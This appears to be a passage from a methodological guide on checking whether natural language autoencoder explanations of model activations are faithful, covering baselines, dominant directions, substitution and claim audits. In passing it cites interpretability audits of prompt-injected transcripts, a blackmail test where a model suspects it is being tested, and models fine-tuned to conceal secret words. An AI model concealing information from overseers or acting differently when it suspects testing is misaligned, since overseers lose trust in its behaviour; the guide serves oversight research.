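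### Check 1: state the claim

The first checks below take the least effort and determine how to interpret the rest. If a check fails, the evaluator should stop or replace the claim with a weaker one.

First, the evaluator should write down the claim the score is meant to support. "The explanations identify the topic" and "the explanations reveal why the model answered yes" require different evidence. Šekrst and Geld think a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recover the activation. If the evaluator claims no more than that, they can stop after the check on length.

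Claims about the text and claims about the model's processing can look very similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option, and tested whether the explanations revealed if the square marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing used a similar prompt but asked whether a misleading square had caused the model's wrong answer, which they determined by removing the square and rerunning the model.

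Denamganaï proves that an explanation cannot contain more information than the transcript about facts that the transcript settles. The explanation might still make that information easier to use, but the evaluator then has to compare it with reading the transcript.

The evaluator should stop here if no possible result would count against the claim. The evaluator must also postpone judging a claim about what caused the model's behaviour if the only available evidence is a score on vectors.

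### Check 2: fix the population

The population is the set of activations the claim covers, defined by model, layer, kind of text and token position. The evaluator should choose it before seeing any scores. The training data is a poor default because about 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, while an auditor may care mainly about conversations.

Token position can matter as much as the kind of text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations, covering every token of four datasets. They had a language model judge whether each explanation concerned the threat an auditor would be looking for. One dataset contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model. Explanations of tokens inside the planted instructions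 were 13 to 66 times as likely to concern the threat as those of tokens outside them. An average over the whole transcript would mostly reflect tokens the auditor doesn't need.

Random sampling can miss short passages too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response in a blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion took up only a small part of them.

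If the scored activations come from a different population than the one the claim covers, the evaluator should collect new activations before computing anything else. An evaluator could not have predicted from a good score on web text that the Qwen NLA would do worse than a constant on competition mathematics.

### Check 3: report the baselines

The minimum comparison is against a shuffled baseline and the mean direction. In the invented example they score 0.896 and 0.947, so R's cosine of 0.801 is worse than both.

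Another useful baseline gives the reconstructor the source text instead of the explanation. When Dingeto did this with the Qwen reconstructor, using the text up to the chosen token, the floor-normalised score was 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the NLA's explanation. Part of that gap exists because the reconstructor was trained on explanation-style text, but the explanations evidently did more than repeat the input.

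Shuffling needs some care. In one of Dingeto's controls, which moved every activation down by one row, a probe scored 0.163 instead of falling to chance, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Moving the activations by half the dataset fixed the problem.

The test items can also give away the answer. In one of Denamganaï's tests, a reconstructor from another NLA ranked a true account of a conversation above false ones 72% of the time, but it still did so 70% of the time with explanations of a different conversation. In the test of whether a hint had caused an answer, calling the hint the cause whenever it pointed to a wrong option gave an AUROC of 0.82 on one set of questions, without any information about the model. Shuffling the explanations would not have revealed this shortcut, so Denamganaï also scored a subset in which every hint was wrong.

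Keeping the text fixed and changing the model can test whether explanations contain something that isn't in the text. Torrielli and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned to conceal different secret words. On identical text, the model's own word appeared in the explanations at 12–25% of positions, and another model's word appeared at no more than 2.8%.

The evaluation ends if the score does not clearly beat the shuffled baseline. If the score beats that baseline but not the mean direction, it supports only the claim that the explanations contain some information about their activations.

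### Check 4: test for dominant directions

In the example, the topic accounts for 96% of the variance after centring. Removing the topic coordinate leaves only the answer coordinate, and the cosine becomes −1 for Q and 1 for R. This check would have revealed Q's mistake without running the rest of the model.

Torrielli and colleagues use two quick measures of dominance to choose which tokens to explain, and both also work as a first screen here. One divides an activation's largest coordinate by the root mean square of all its coordinates. The other is the share of the activation's squared length that comes from coordinates whose median size is more than ten times the median over all coordinates. The second measure would miss the constant in the invented example because that constant is only three times the median, so it doesn't replace splitting the cosine by coordinate, as Timkey and van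 Schijndel did, or removing PC1.

What counts as a failure depends on the claim. If removing the dominant direction eliminates the gap between matched and shuffled pairs, the evaluator can still claim that the explanations convey that direction. In the example, Q supports a claim about topics but not one about answers.

### Check 5: check the length

All four activations in the example are equally long, and P is only 5% too short, so length explains none of the differences between the scores.

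In real data, excluding unusually long activation vectors may change which part of the transcript the score covers. Torrielli and colleagues found that measures computed from the activation vector, such as its length and how concentrated it is, were the best single predictors of a relevant explanation in 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. High values marked the relevant tokens for some threats, and low values for others. Reporting the score with and without the long activations is safer than dropping them by default.

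If the ranking of two methods depends on a few activations with large norms, the evaluator should not declare a winner. A score that ignores norm can't support a claim that the explanation preserves the model's behaviour if replacing the true norms with the median changes the model's output.

### Check 6: substitute the reconstruction into the model

Q fails this check in the example, even though it has the highest cosine, because the probability of "yes" falls from 0.88 to 0.12. With P the probability is 0.5, and R leaves the output unchanged.

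R's success doesn't make its statement about cooking true, because the later layer never uses the topic. The test supports only the parts of an explanation that affect the measured output. A claim about several kinds of behaviour therefore needs several prompts that make the model use different parts of the activation.

If the mean activation or a shuffled reconstruction does no more damage than the matched reconstruction, the evaluator should not claim that the explanation preserves behaviour. If neither control does much damage, the evaluator should try a different position or prompt.

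### Check 7: audit the claims with an independent reconstructor

The last check changes one claim at a time and reconstructs the activation again. Suppose the explanation in the example is "law, yes", which is entirely correct. Changing "yes" to "no" lowers the floor-normalised score from 1 to 0.923, a drop of 0.077. The claim would count as grounded at Dingeto's threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.10, although it is the only claim that affects the model's output. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to detect claims about small directions but higher than the noise. Dingeto estimated the noise from edits that should not have mattered, 95% of which changed the score by less than 0.017.

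The evaluator should then repeat the audit with a reconstructor that never trained on the audited verbalizer's explanations. The exact style of the descriptions it trains on may matter little. In the artificial stories, Dingeto also trained an independent reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of facts, and the results changed by only about 0.05.

Grounded claims still have to be compared with the source. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes rewarding a verbalizer when the specific terms it used, such as names and numbers, appeared in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this fact-checking score rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on held-out data, while the FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419, so an evaluator who looked only at the FVE would have missed the change. The verbalizer may have learned partly to copy words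 from the source, which does not ensure that its statements are true.

If claims are grounded only with the original reconstructor, the evaluator should not take their wording literally. If the source contradicts a claim, the claim is false even if both reconstructors depend on it. Generating more explanations and keeping the best is unlikely to help much. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

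### What a report should disclose

An explanation's usefulness and its truth should be measured separately. When Lek and colleagues gave a judge only the released Qwen NLA's explanations, the judge picked the real continuation of the text from ten options 98% of the time, even though 93% of that NLA's claims lacked support in the source. Variation between training runs also matters. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations reveal fabricated information, but the results varied so much between runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of their NLA.

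A report should include:

- the claim, and the result that would have counted against it
- the model, layer, texts and token positions, with the number of activations and any exclusions
- how the evaluator rescaled and centred the vectors, and which texts supplied the mean
- the plain cosine and FVE, with the anisotropy, shuffled baseline and mean-direction baseline for the same activations
- PC1's share of the variance, and the scores without PC1
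- the rule for restoring length, and the raw output changes for the reconstruction, the mean and a shuffled reconstruction
- the number of claims audited, the threshold, the share of valid edits, the reconstructors used and the share of claims that were true
- the variation between training runs, and the model and prompt behind each automated judge
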